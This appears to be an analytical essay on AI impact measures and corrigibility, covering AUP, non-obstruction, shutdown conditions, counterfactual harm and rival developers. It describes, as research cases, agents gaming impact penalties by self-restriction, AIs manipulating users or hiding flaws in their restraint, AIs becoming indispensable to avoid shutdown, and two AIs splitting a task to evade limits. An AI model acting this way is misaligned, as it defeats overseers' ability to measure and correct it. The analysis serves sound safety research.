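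The same applies to an AI that builds another machine. In the earlier successor example, an obedient machine raised its builder's attainable utility from 0.20 to 0.80, but only to 0.21 with a restraint that the builder couldn't remove. If the builder adds the restraint after finishing the machine, the total impact is 0.60 + 0.59 = 1.19, compared with 0.01 if the restraint is there from the start.

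If the builder finishes the powerful part of the program before the restraint, its attainable utility rises to 0.80, even if it plans to add the restraint before pressing the start button, because it could already start the machine without one. To keep the score low, it has to write the restraint before the machine becomes powerful, or make sure that the powerful part can't run alone.

### The size of a step

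Whether the creation and the talk count as one step or two also depends on how the designers divide up time. If "populate the planet" is a single action that includes both, its impact is 0.02. Dividing it in two raises the impact to 1.18. Dividing the creation itself into ten stages, each of which lowers attainable utility by 0.06, adds nothing, because the ten stages still total 0.60. Smaller steps raise the total only when they separate a fall in attainable utility from a rise.

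Turner showed that dividing actions more finely can never lower the penalty. He found this reassuring, because if a coarse division is strict enough, any finer version of it will be too. But the result doesn't help designers find a coarse division that is strict enough, and very fine steps create another problem. If attainable utility rises or falls by 0.001 at each of a thousand steps, the total impact is 1, even if attainable utility ends where it began.

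A later comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, apparently by Turner, announced a new version of the long-term penalty that seemed to give the same result however one divided the actions. This would remove an arbitrary choice, but the species plan could then no longer score 0.02 under one division and 1.18 under another. Its single score would have to reflect whether the talk makes up for the creation.

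### An agent that gives up options to lower its score

Armstrong argued in 2020 that AUP makes an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. By his definition, an agent is inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. Something in its environment could exploit this by taking reward from the agent and giving it nothing useful in return.

His example is a robot that earns a reward for standing on a blue button eight moves away. Its one auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button, which it does not intend to do. The robot starts and ends seven moves from the red button and passes within three moves of it on the way.

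Suppose each move of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth and the penalty weight is 1. The red button is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, from the start and 0.9³, or about 0.73, from the nearest point. The robot gets a total penalty of 0.25 as it approaches the red button and another 0.25 as it moves away. The blue button is worth 0.43, so going there scores −0.07 and the robot stays where it is.

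Now suppose the robot can first block itself from moving south for twelve moves, without using any time. The red button is to the south, so the robot could reach it on the fifteenth move at the earliest. This lowers the attainable value of the red button from 0.48 to 0.21, for a single penalty of 0.27. The robot can then walk straight past the button without further penalty, because moving towards it no longer helps the robot reach it any sooner. The plan scores 0.43 − 0.27 = 0.16, so the robot chooses it.

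Armstrong found that changing the baseline doesn't solve the problem. Under the inaction and starting-state baselines, the robot in the comparison world stays seven moves from the red button. The real robot therefore benefits from ensuring it can never reach the button in fewer than seven moves.

Turner's proof that AUP is consistent is compatible with this. He proved that the AI expects to score a given plan the same later as it does now. Armstrong's robot fails a different test, because it would give something up to change which options it has.

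The robot had no reason to go south, and its voluntary limit on doing so ends after twelve moves, though an observer might find the limit encouraging. The limit improves the robot's score and makes it more active, since without it the robot would have stayed where it was. When a powerful AI accepts a restraint after someone has switched it on, a lower impact score is therefore weak evidence that the restraint has made anyone safer.

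One more favourable reply to Armstrong was that an agent might compensate for such a limit by becoming more powerful in one narrow way instead of in general, which is sometimes what people want.

In a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong traced the problem to the way AUP calculates what the agent could achieve with the best possible actions, not to the resetting of the stepwise baseline. A penalty that doesn't depend on the agent's best possible actions is "kinda time-consistent", he wrote. The penalty in his paper with Levinstein, which uses a list of measurements, is of that kind, but it ignores unused power. AUP counts changes in unused power, which gives an agent a reason to manipulate how much there seems to be.

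A commenter on the follow-up questioned whether an agent could ever restrict itself with no downside, for example by breaking its own legs, without this counting as one of its ordinary actions. The commenter also suggested that the trick depends on what calculates the penalty. If a separate program calculated it and assumed the robot could still move south, the robot would gain nothing by blocking itself.

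## People who switch on a powerful AI and judge it by what they can still attain

AUP scores an AI's actions by what the AI itself could achieve. One can also compare what *people* could achieve with the AI switched on and without it. This comparison uses the same baseline as Armstrong and Levinstein, a world where the AI was never created. Unlike their measure, it counts whatever people could do with the AI's power, even if they never use it.

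The answer depends on which people we mean. In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) gives the example of a traffic jam, which is serious for commuters who are late for work but not for anyone else.

### Non-obstruction

In 2020 Turner proposed a test called non-obstruction. An AI passes the test for a set of goals if, for every goal in the set, people would do at least as well with the AI on as with it off:

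V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in the set

V_P(on) is the score people could expect for goal P if they switched the AI on and then pursued P, and V_P(off) is the score they could expect if they left it off.

Turner illustrates this with a small game that can end in pancakes, donuts or dogs. The player can choose donuts or dogs herself, or switch on an AI that chooses for her and can also bring about pancakes. An AI that always makes pancakes suits a player who likes pancakes best but obstructs one who prefers dogs. An AI that always picks dogs obstructs a player who prefers donuts. Any fixed choice obstructs somebody, because the ending no longer depends on what the player wants.

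The score for each goal depends on what people would do to pursue it and on how the AI would respond. Turner assumes that people follow the best plan they can come up with, given their real abilities, so the score reflects their ignorance and mistakes. The AI runs the same program whatever the goal, but it may respond differently to different behaviour. For example, if the AI shuts down on request, the result depends on whether people's goal leads them to make that request.

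The test is about results, so an AI can pass without having a goal or good intentions. By Turner's account, calculators pass easily, but a benevolent AI would fail if switching it on set off a nuclear bomb through some unlikely chain of events. He leaves out silly goals, such as nobody ever switching on an AI, because switching on any AI would obstruct them.

Turner calls an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it and doesn't manipulate them. He argues that people value corrigibility mainly because it keeps the AI from getting in their way. But a corrigible AI can still do harm. For example, an AI that hurts a random person every day and otherwise does nothing is corrigible as long as people can switch it off.

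Conversely, the test can treat switching on an AI as harmless even if nobody can correct it. For example, an AI might hide somewhere, pay people back for the little energy it uses and destroy itself once they have built a friendly AI. However powerful this AI is, it passes the test because it obstructs no one.

### Gains and losses

Suppose people have three goals, which they could attain without an AI to degrees of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. They are considering three equally powerful AIs. One would destroy everything, one would obey everybody, and one takes no orders and has a restraint that nobody can remove.

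| AI | What people could attain | Mean change, counting gains and losses | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive | 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Obedient | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Restrained | 0.41, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.003 | 0 |

A measure that counts gains and losses alike ranks the obedient AI as worse than the destructive one, because people start low on the scale and have more to gain than to lose. If they could already attain more than 0.45 on average, the destructive AI would rank as worse. Even then, the measure would penalise the obedient AI for helping.

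Counting only losses gives both the obedient and the restrained AI a score of zero. Zero is a sensible score if people want to know whether switching on an AI would leave them worse off. But they can't use it to judge whether the AI would change much, since the obedient AI would more than double what they could attain on average.

In his account of non-obstruction, Turner describes an AI's overall impact as the area between two curves, which show what people can attain for each goal with the AI on and with it off. That area grows whether people gain or lose. Non-obstruction depends only on whether people lose, which happens wherever the curve with the AI on falls below the curve with it off.

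AUP counts gains in the AI's abilities as impact because a more capable AI may be harder to stop. But people often build an AI to become more capable themselves. A commenter on Turner's 2018 post objected that an impact measure based on what people could attain would therefore stop the AI from ever helping them. The commenter expected AUP to have the same fault to the extent that the AI's abilities resemble people's.

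Turner replied that people are more likely to switch off an AI that does things they dislike, which would reduce what the AI could attain. An unpopular action therefore gets an extra penalty. This reply works only if the measure tracks the AI's own attainable utilities. If it tracks what people can attain, the AI still gets a penalty for helping them, and the penalty grows with the amount of help.

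The commenter was only partly satisfied, because an AI might know that people wanted it to deflect an asteroid but be unable to do so within its impact limit. The commenter doubted that any impact measure could avoid relying on human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful things. Turner answered that people had wrongly thought several earlier problems with impact measures were unsolvable.

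A contributor quoted in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* raises a similar concern about society as a whole. AI may make the world change so fast that people can no longer steer it without AI. They would then want AI to help enforce agreements, negotiate and improve their institutions, all of which would have a large impact. A rule that counts only losses would allow this help, while a rule that also counts gains might not.

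### A small loss on one goal for a large gain on another

Non-obstruction can still prevent some help, because it requires that nobody lose anything on any goal. One critic of Turner's proposal described people who can't yet tell two goals apart and follow the same plan for both, which happens to work much better for one.

Suppose this plan would attain 0.50 for the first goal and 0.20 for the second, and the AI knows a better plan that would attain 0.495 and 0.45. People who weren't sure which goal they had would probably want to hear about the better plan. But telling them would lower their score on the first goal by 0.005, so an AI that had to be strictly non-obstructive would not tell them.

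Turner suggested allowing a small margin, and the critic agreed that this would deal with the likely cases. For instance, people might have to keep at least 98 per cent of what they could attain without the AI. For the first goal the minimum would be 0.49, so the AI could tell them about the better plan.

However, a margin for each AI could add up to a large loss. If people switched on 35 AI systems one after another, and each reduced what they could still attain by 2 per cent, they would end up able to attain less than half of what they could at the start. Turner accepted that a group of AIs might steer the world in a bad direction even if each was non-obstructive by itself.

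The critic also asked how skilful people are supposed to be in this test. If they always find the best plan, an AI could pass by giving them great opportunities while making the slightest mistake disastrous. Using people's real abilities avoids this but requires predicting what they would do for every goal, which nobody knows how to calculate. Turner replied that he meant non-obstruction as a way to think about AI, not as a rule for an AI to follow. He compared it to Kepler's laws, which describe orbits but are not a method for getting to the moon.

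### Unused capacity that people can release

In the table, the restrained AI scores 0.003 because people can't use most of its power. If an engineer could delete the restraint and give the AI orders, people could attain 0.90 for each goal, as they could with the obedient AI. The mean change would then be 0.50, even if nobody ever deleted the restraint. Building the same AI therefore has a large impact if someone can remove its restraint and a small one if nobody can.

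This fills a gap in AUP, which counts only the builder's access to a new machine. A measure of what people can attain includes the engineer's access, as long as the engineer is one of the people it covers.

What people can attain also depends on what they know. If the restraint has a flaw that nobody knows about, none of their plans will exploit it. Publishing the flaw would make the AI no more powerful, but it would raise what people can attain to 0.90. A laboratory that scores the AI before switching it on should therefore include the chance of such a discovery. With a 10 per cent chance, people could expect to attain 0.459, 0.36 and 0.54, and the mean change would be 0.053 instead of 0.003.

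Releasing the AI may also be dangerous. Suppose that deleting the restraint gives people an obedient AI half the time and a destructive one the other half. The expected score is then 0.45 for every goal. People who understood the odds would delete the restraint if they had the first or second goal, since keeping it would give them only 0.41 or 0.30. They would keep it if they had the third goal, for which they could already attain 0.50.

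People could therefore attain 0.45, 0.45 and 0.50, at least as much as without the AI on every goal. The AI passes the test, although pursuing either of the first two goals would mean risking everything on a coin toss. If people wrongly thought that deleting the restraint was safe, they would also delete it for the third goal and get 0.45 instead of 0.50, so the AI would fail. The non-obstruction test can therefore detect a danger caused by people's misjudgement, but an AI can pass it despite a terrible risk if the average result is good enough.

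In reply to TurnTrout, the commenter johnswentworth raised the question of whether to count what people can really attain or what they believe they can attain. The example was people who believe in ghosts and want the ghosts to be happy. If the measure uses their beliefs, anything that convinces them the ghosts are happy counts as success, which rewards deception. If it uses the facts, it isn't clear what their goal means, because there are no ghosts.

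Turner agreed and added a more practical case. A person is about to drive off a cliff and will realise it if she keeps thinking. Her estimate of what she can attain would then fall sharply, so an AI whose goal was to keep the estimate high would distract her. Likewise, an AI whose goal was to keep its owners' estimates steady would have a reason to hide a fault in its own restraint. Turner concluded that the equations weren't accurate enough to give to an AI as its objective. He hoped that AUP would make an AI non-obstructive in practice, without it having to calculate what people could attain.

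### Being able to switch the AI off

People who can't direct a powerful AI may still be able to stop it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) examine how far this protects them. In their model, an AI acts, a person then decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the AI decides how to respond. They call an AI non-obstructive if people do at least as well under its policy as they would if it shut down, and if this remains true when people's goals and behaviour change in specified ways.

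They prove that an AI passes this test if and only if it meets two conditions. It must always shut down when asked, even if the person would not normally have made that request. It must also ensure that the person is *vigilant*, meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever she would expect, from what she knows, to be worse off if the AI continued. The result covers every change in people's goals and behaviour that leaves them vigilant.

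Both conditions are necessary because the test covers so many possible goals. If an AI ignores even one request in a million, there is some goal for which this would set people back so far that they would have done better to shut the AI down. The same is true if the person occasionally fails to notice a problem.

Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that can manipulate its user and do the opposite of what she tells it. If it works out what she really wants, it can still shut down at the right times. But if she comes to value being obeyed, her expected score is −1 with this chatbot and 0 if it shuts down. The chatbot therefore obstructs her, although it served her earlier goals well.

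To pass, the restrained AI in the table only has to shut down on request and not stop people from noticing when they should ask for this. It can refuse to do anything else they ask, such as curing diseases or designing machines. Its unused capacity makes no difference to the result.

This test compares keeping the AI on with shutting it down, not with never having switched it on, so an AI can pass by making itself indispensable. Suppose a city could attain 0.40 without an AI. It switches one on to run its electricity supply, and after ten years nobody remembers how to do the job. The city can now attain 0.35 with the AI, but only 0.05 if the AI shuts down. The AI passes because keeping it on is better than a shutdown by 0.30, although the city would have been better off never switching it on.

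To prevent this, Carey and Everitt add a condition they call caution. It must always be possible to shut the AI down without leaving people below some neutral level of utility, which their model lets designers choose. If designers choose 0.40, the level the city could have attained without the AI, the AI fails the condition, because a shutdown would leave the city at 0.05. The test then uses the never-created baseline again.

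They also count an AI as shut down only when every agent it created has shut down too, so shutting it down is more complicated than cutting its power. An AI that controls an electricity network may also have to return control to people before it can stop safely.

Designing an AI that meets these conditions is hard. An older method, utility indifference, gives the AI extra reward to make up for what it loses in a shutdown, so that it neither seeks nor avoids one. But the AI plans as though nobody will ask it to shut down, so it may create other agents that won't stop when asked. A later method, causal indifference, has the AI prepare for a shutdown request without trying to influence whether it comes, which gives the AI a reason not to create such agents. Neither method ensures that people have the information they need to be vigilant.

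*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) proposes another method, which rewards each action during training according to how well it would have served the AI's original goal if the AI had rejected any updates. In tests on simple navigation puzzles and on language models writing code, systems trained this way accepted shutdown and changes to their goals, and still performed well when nobody changed anything. This is evidence that an AI can accept correction and still do its job well, though the tests were much simpler than restraining an AI that could take over a country's power supply.

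Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that imposes obedience, vigilance and caution directly. However, vigilance and caution are defined in terms of what people really want. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who knew that could simply build an AI to pursue it. They suggest that AUP might help with caution, because it encourages small or reversible effects without requiring full knowledge of human values.

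### A restraint that might fail

The restrained AI scored 0.003 on the assumption that its restraint would hold. Suppose instead that there is a 2 per cent chance that the restraint fails completely and the AI destroys everything.

| Goal | Without the AI | If the restraint holds | With a 2 per cent chance of failure | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.402 | +0.002 |
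| Second | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.294 | −0.006 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.490 | −0.010 |

The mean change is now about 0.006, twice what it was before but still tiny compared with 0.40 for the destructive AI. Few people would accept a one-in-fifty chance of losing everything for an extra 0.01 on one goal, yet the score makes this look like a minor decision.

Part of the problem is that the small gain on the first goal cancels the risk of losing that goal altogether. Calculating the impact separately for success and failure and then taking the average avoids this and raises the score to 0.011. The score is still very small because the calculation multiplies the loss by its low probability.

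The AI violates strict non-obstruction, since people can expect to do worse on the second and third goals. It would do so even if the chance of failure were one in a billion, and Turner meant the margin to prevent such unreasonable results. With the 98 per cent threshold, people must keep at least 0.294 for the second goal and 0.490 for the third. The AI gives them exactly this much, so the margin that let the AI give good advice also lets people switch on an AI with a 2 per cent chance of destroying everything.

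A measure could instead use the worst possible outcome. The restrained AI would then score 0.40, the same as the destructive one. But so would any AI with the slightest chance of destroying everything, so the score wouldn't change if a laboratory reduced the risk from 2 per cent to one in a million. A separate limit on the chance of disaster would be more useful, because a low average couldn't then make up for a high risk.

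Another option is to make the utilities reflect people's dislike of risk. Carey and Everitt assume that this has already been done, noting that someone who is averse to risk in a quantity may be neutral about risk in its logarithm. Suppose that, in the example, a failure would leave people with 0.001 for the second goal instead of nothing. Averaging the logarithms makes the gamble worth the same as a certain 0.268, which is about 11 per cent below the 0.30 they could attain without the AI. The restrained AI then fails the 98 per cent test.

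If failure would leave people with nothing, the logarithm is negative infinity, and no chance of failure is small enough to accept, just as under the worst-case rule. Designers therefore have to decide how bad total failure would be before they can say how much risk is tolerable.

### Whose goals count, and from when

Turner's game has only one human player, so it doesn't cover people who want different things. Suppose an AI obeys only its owner. What the owner can attain rises from 0.40 to 0.90, while what her neighbour can attain falls from 0.40 to 0.10, so their average rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The AI is non-obstructive if the set of goals includes only the owner's, but it badly obstructs the neighbour.

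The figures in the first table describe what people could attain if they all pursued the same goal. Even the AI that obeys everybody can't give 0.90 to two people who ask for opposite things. When people compete for the AI's help, some may do worse than they would have without it.

People may also want an AI to obstruct some goals. Turner describes an AI that helps with everything except torture, which would reduce the danger of misuse. He thought this would probably be hard to achieve, and at the time he was more worried about accidents than about misuse. Deciding which goals it should obstruct also requires a moral judgement.

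It can also be unclear when the comparison should begin. In a discussion of how people judge impact, two commenters considered what it means for another driver to do nothing. The driver could fall asleep at the wheel or never have left the garage, and one commenter took the inaction baseline to mean the second. The other replied that the roads in the comparison world would then always be empty, so anyone who couldn't drive at 120 miles an hour would always count as impacted. This commenter preferred to compare events with what people had expected, but accepted that this comparison also depends on an imagined world and that there may be no natural baseline.

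A simulated AI has an obvious starting point, the beginning of the test. Judging a real AI from the moment somebody switches it on leaves out what people did to prepare for it, though that moment seems just as natural a starting point. Suppose a country closes most of its power stations because a new AI is about to take over the supply. Before the project began, people could attain 0.40. On the day the AI is ready, they can attain only 0.20 without it and 0.25 with it. Switching it on is then non-obstructive, although the whole project has left people worse off.

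A comparison that begins before the project gives the right answer about the power stations, but it requires guessing what would otherwise have happened over a longer period. People who decided not to switch on this AI might later have switched on a very similar one. A commenter pointed out that the first AI could then be compared with the second, the second with a third, and so on almost indefinitely.

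Turner replied that "off" should mean what people could reasonably do by their own efforts, perhaps over a month. This keeps the comparison simple and answers the commenter's puzzle. But a month is too short to include most of what a powerful AI might do, or the slow decline of the skills people would need to manage without it. Over a longer period, it is harder to assume that nobody else would have built a similar AI.

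## A developer whose rival would have built the same system

Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that if a blocked signal kept the AI from starting, its designers would probably try again. The world in which the signal was blocked would then contain the same AI, started perhaps an hour later, and would look much like the world in which the signal got through, however powerful the AI was. They suggest stopping the AI from taking later attempts into account, but leave the details to other work.

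A rival company can have the same effect as a second attempt. Suppose people could attain 0.70 on average for their goals if nobody built a certain system, and 0.20 if somebody did, so the system shifts attainable utility by 0.50. If one developer holds back, a rival builds the same system with a probability of 0.9. Without the developer's system, people can therefore expect

0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.25

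The baseline already includes 0.45 of the loss, so the developer's impact is 0.05. In general, if a system shifts attainable utility by D and someone else would have built it with probability q, the developer's impact is D(1 − q).

The developer's impact can be low even if no single rival is likely to build the system. If ten rivals each have an independent 20 per cent chance of building it, the probability that at least one does is about 0.89, and the developer's impact is again about 0.05.

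The rival can do the same calculation. If both developers have an impact budget of 0.10 and each is 90 per cent sure that the other would build the system anyway, each scores 0.05 and goes ahead. Together they cause a loss of 0.50, five times either budget. A developer without rivals would have scored 0.50 and stopped, so competition has made the same system acceptable. Arbital's two AIs, each ready to do the other's work, are in the same position.

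The arithmetic is correct. The figure of 0.05 describes how much difference one developer's choice makes, given what the other will do, but it is a poor measure of how much the system changes the world.

The probability of 0.9 also depends on how the developer frames the question. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probabilities, but they mention that someone interested in what switching on the AI *causes* might prefer a different comparison. The choice hardly matters for rivals in their set-up, because a random blockage in a gas carries no information about other companies, but a decision not to build does carry some. Suppose the developer would hold back mainly if the system looked dangerous, and rivals would see much the same evidence, so that they build in only 60 per cent of the cases where the developer doesn't. With the conditional probability, the baseline contains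 0.30 of the loss and the developer's impact is 0.20. If the developer asks only what its decision would cause, with everyone's evidence as it is now, the impact is still 0.05.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Philosophers have run into the same problem while trying to define harm. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) states the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event is harmful overall to a person if they would have been better off in the closest possible world where it didn't happen. The never-created baseline applies this comparison to switching on an AI.

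The account has trouble with pre-emption, where one event causes a loss before a backup can. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) includes an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

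It also has trouble with overdetermination, where several events happen and each would have been enough to cause the outcome. *Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) discusses a case in which two people independently shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. If one of them had not fired, the other's shot would still have killed the victim, so neither shooting counts as harmful.

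If a developer's launch leads a rival to drop its own project, this is a case of pre-emption, but if both launch the same system on the same day, it is one of overdetermination.

Bradley considers the counterfactual account of harm the most plausible one available but also fatally flawed, according to de Villiers-Botha's *Harm* (2017). Besides the problem of pre-emption, he objects that the account confuses harming people with failing to benefit them. If Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that decides not to build a useful AI harms everyone the AI would have helped. Bradley concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved notions should replace it. Designers of impact measures could give up the word "harm",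 but they would still have to choose a world to compare against.

*The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* attributes these problems to judging every act by the same criterion, and proposes giving priority to the alternatives relevant in a given situation. The developer would then have to decide whether letting the rival build the system is a relevant alternative, which is the point in dispute.

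### Developers who do harm together

In 1984 Derek Parfit suggested that several acts can together harm someone even if none of them does so alone. Tomlin (2022), in *Impure Non-Identity Problem*, describes this as one of Parfit's puzzles in "moral mathematics". Neil Feit later developed the suggestion into a theory of plural harm. Carlson and colleagues explain the idea with pearls, which can form a circle together although no single pearl can.

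In the simplest version, several events together harm a person if she would have been better off had none of them happened, and if this isn't true of any smaller group of them. The second condition excludes irrelevant events. Without it, the two shootings and the song of a nearby blackbird would together count as harming the victim.

This works well for two simultaneous launches. People would be no better off if only one were cancelled, but they would be better off by 0.50 if both were, so the two launches together harm them.

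Pre-emption is harder because the theory covers only events that happened, and the rival never launched anything. But the rival did make preparations. If the rival was certain to build, the developer's launch and the rival's preparations together satisfy both conditions. If the rival would have built with a probability of 0.9, and we judge by expected outcomes, the developer's launch by itself leaves people 0.05 worse off. The launch alone then meets the first condition, so the pair no longer counts as harmful.

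Feit's preferred version deals with this by measuring the amount of harm. The launch alone harms people by 0.05, while the launch and the preparations together harm them by 0.50, because neither alone would account for so large a loss. This describes the developer's situation well, but it has the awkward implication that a company that bought some chips and never built anything is part of a harmful pair.

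Carlson and colleagues argue that Feit's theory fails for a different reason. A man with a terrible headache takes two painkillers, which cure it but give him mild heartburn. Either pill alone would have cured the headache without the heartburn, and he would have taken each pill whether or not he took the other. Each pill therefore harms him, and Feit's theory implies that two equally harmful events also harm him together. But he would have been worse off with no pills, and neither pill is beneficial by itself, so the theory also implies that the pair benefits him. The same events can't be both harmful and beneficial overall. Jedenheim Edling revised the theory to handle further cases of pre-emption, but Carlson and colleagues find the same contradiction in the new version.

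In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit withdrew his earlier claim that we should sometimes appeal to the effects of what people do together, and wrote that "the mistake was mine". The draft defends act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own consequences. A developer who accepted this view could consistently use the figure of 0.05, provided the forecast about the rival was honest.

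Plural harm also doesn't provide a score for any single developer's decision. One could divide the joint effect among the developers by averaging what each adds over every possible order of building. With two developers, the first to build adds 0.50 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.25, and the scores add up to the true total. But with ten developers each gets 0.05, which is within the budget of 0.10, so all ten go ahead.

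### Measuring harm against a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep the counterfactual account but let the user choose the comparison. Their measure requires a default action, which might be giving a patient a placebo or following the standard clinical guidelines. The harm of an action is the expected value of

max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

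They illustrate it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both leave 80 per cent of patients alive. The first treatment causes no harm compared with no treatment, because it never kills a patient who would have recovered. The second has a harm of 0.1, because half of the 20 per cent it kills would have recovered untreated.

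Benefit is calculated the same way, with the two utilities swapped. Benefit minus harm is the overall change in expected utility, which is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for the first and 0.4 − 0.1 for the second), so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues instead subtract the weighted harm from the agent's utility. This has the same form as a task reward with an impact penalty, except that the penalty counts only losses.

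The obvious default action for the developer is to hold back. If the rival can still respond, the result is again 0.05. There are two ways to keep the rival out of the comparison.

One method of measuring the developer's impact is to stipulate a default in which nobody builds. The other comes from the appendices to *Counterfactual harm*, where Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. The calculation finds the direct harm of Alice's theft by removing the theft but keeping Eve's actual behaviour. Eve stole nothing, so Bob keeps his clubs in the comparison, and Alice has harmed him. The table applies both methods to a developer whose rival builds only if the developer doesn't.

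| Comparison | Score for building | Score for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| The developer holds back and the rival responds | 0.05 | 0 |
| Nobody builds | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The developer holds back and the rival's behaviour stays as it was | 0.50 | 0 |

If we stipulate a default in which nobody builds, the developer's system gets its full score of 0.50. But a developer who holds back now scores 0.45, because the rival will probably build and make the result differ from the default. The difference between the two choices is still 0.05, so the new default hardly affects the decision. It also gives the developer a reason to sabotage the rival, since that is the only way to score zero. The starting-state baseline similarly gave an AI a reason to stop other people from changing anything.

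Keeping the rival's behaviour fixed does better. The developer scores 0.50 for building and zero for holding back, and has no reason for sabotage. This seems to be the best available answer to pre-emption, but it doesn't help with overdetermination. If both developers launch, the calculation removes one launch and keeps the other, so each developer scores zero. A developer could exploit this by giving its designs to the rival. Once the rival has built the system too, the rival's launch is held fixed, and the developer's score falls from 0.50 to zero.

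Richens and colleagues describe the direct harm of an act as its effect apart from what other agents do in response. A powerful AI may itself be an agent, so if the calculation kept its behaviour fixed along with the rival's, it would leave out everything the AI did, and building the AI would seem harmless. The developer has to exclude effects that come about through its rival's behaviour while still counting those that come about through its own AI's behaviour.

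Beckers and colleagues object that people can tailor the result by choosing which effects to include. Richens and colleagues reply that in causal analysis, the person asking the question ordinarily makes such choices. They also offer no general method for choosing the default. For instance, whether a doctor's inaction harmed a patient depends on whether the doctor had a duty to treat him.

### A default level of well-being

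Beckers and colleagues use a default utility in place of a default action. In their definition, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for her than both the default and an alternative outcome. To decide what caused the outcome, they may hold some facts fixed at their actual values. If they hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill Batman, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death. Likewise, if they hold fixed that the rival didn't build the system, the developer's launch caused people's loss. If both companies launched, the two launches are a complete cause only when taken together.

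Whether the developer *harmed* anyone then depends on the default utility. If the default is 0.70, the utility people could attain if nobody built the system, then the developer harmed them. But if the rival was certain to build it, somebody could argue that the default should be 0.20, the utility people could expect anyway. With that default, the developer did no harm, because the outcome is no worse than the default.

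Beckers and colleagues show that harm can depend on custom. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where his income depends on tips, but perhaps not in a European country where nobody expects to leave one. They accept that reasonable people will disagree about defaults and consider this flexibility an advantage. I think it is a weakness in an impact measure, because if every company in an industry builds dangerous systems, people may come to expect them, and each new system will look less harmful when compared with that lower default.

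Richens and colleagues object that holding facts fixed can also blame the wrong person. In their example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried a rescue, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's decision counts as harmful, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

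### Building a safer version first

The developer may claim that its system is better than the one its rival would build. Suppose the developer's system would leave people with 0.50, the rival's would leave them with 0.20, and the rival is certain to build if the developer doesn't. Compared with letting the rival build, the developer's launch does no harm and has a benefit of 0.30. With the rival's behaviour held fixed, the launch does a direct harm of 0.20.

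Two examples in *Counterfactual harm* have this structure. In the first, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the second, Alice shoots Bob from a distance because Eve is about to torture him to death and there is no other way to spare him. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first case, but many would deny it in the second, even though the causal structure is the same. Richens and colleagues conclude that people are judging direct harm in the first case and total harm in the second. They note that Alice shot Bob because of what Eve would otherwise have done, but stole from him because she wanted the money. A developer who says it is building the system only to prevent something worse is claiming a motive like Alice's in the shooting, and that is difficult to check.

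Beckers and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle. Its passenger, Bob, is injured, but less badly than he would have been in a collision. They classify this as harm but not "strict harm", since the alternative was worse. The manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If the model should include that option, and Bob is right that he would have avoided the obstacle, he suffered strict harm.

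The developer's argument has the same weak point. It considers only two options, building the system and leaving it to the rival. If the two companies could have agreed that neither would build it, the safer version was not the best outcome available, and people could have kept 0.70 instead of 0.50.

This matters for real safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out what precautions they will take. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 and OpenAI's framework of April 2025 both tie some of the developer's duties to what its competitors do. Suppose two companies each promise to pause unless the other is likely to go ahead. If each expects the other to pause, both pause, but if each expects the other to build, both build, and each can truthfully say that its forecast was correct. The outcome therefore depends on what the companies believe about each other and whether they can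 check those beliefs.

### A patch for many low-impact AIs

Armstrong and Levinstein recognised that a series of AIs might have a large impact together even if none did individually. They propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce, so that it calculates its impact as though the others were switched off. This works for two copies of the developer's system, because each copy compares a world with one such system to a world with none and scores 0.50.

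But the same paper uses indifference to produce a large joint impact. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and people want to deflect it with a laser. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, so they ask one AI for the horizontal coordinate and another for the vertical one. Each evaluates its actions only in worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so supplying one has almost no impact. Both AIs therefore supply their coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid.

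Armstrong and Levinstein present this as a way to get useful work from cautious machines, and expect each AI's penalty to still prevent it from escaping or hiding something dangerous in its answer. It also shows that indifference can miss joint impact. In the table, two AIs have a joint impact of 0.50, either because each can do the whole job or because each does a necessary half.

| | Each AI's score with the other running | Each AI's score with the other assumed off |
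|---|---|---|
| Each can do the whole job | 0 | 0.50 |
| Each does a necessary half | 0.50 | 0 |

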